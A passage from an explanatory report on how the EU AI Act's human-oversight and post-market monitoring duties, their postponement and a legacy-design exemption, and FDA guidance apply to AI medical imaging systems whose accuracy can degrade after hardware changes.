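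*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises Article 14 for concentrating on providers, arguing that this doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause automation bias. It also argues that the duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. The chest X-ray experiment mentioned earlier suggests that awareness alone may achieve little.

### The postponement

Articles 14 and 15 don't apply yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products under Annex I. The EU said this was mainly because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that have to enforce the rules.

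Article 72 will probably have little practical effect before the new dates, even though the postponement doesn't mention this article, which is in another chapter. The monitoring it requires has to show whether a system meets requirements that are not yet in force, and the rules that define high-risk systems are postponed too.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't significantly changed.

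This exemption fits poorly with how vision models fail. A hospital that replaces its scanners may greatly reduce a model's accuracy without changing the model's design. The exemption still appears to apply, because it depends on the design and not on how well the system works.

Some product laws replace most of the Act's duties. The machinery law has done so since July 2026, and the Commission must add corresponding safety requirements to it by August 2028. For other products, including medical devices, the Commission can limit particular duties where product law already gives equal protection.

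### What the US regulator recommends

According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, wrote in draft guidance that the performance of AI devices "may change or degrade over time". The agency also wrote that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring it.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* contains only recommendations and is labeled "Draft – Not for Implementation". The FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its agenda for new guidance. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the agency has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including whether human experts should review their output.

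In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on a related subject, planned changes to AI devices. A manufacturer can describe future changes in advance and agree with the FDA on how to test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided the device remains safe and effective. This guidance is also nonbinding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

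Such a plan covers changes to the AI device itself, so a plan for Mia would not have led anyone to retest it after the Scottish X-ray machines were upgraded.
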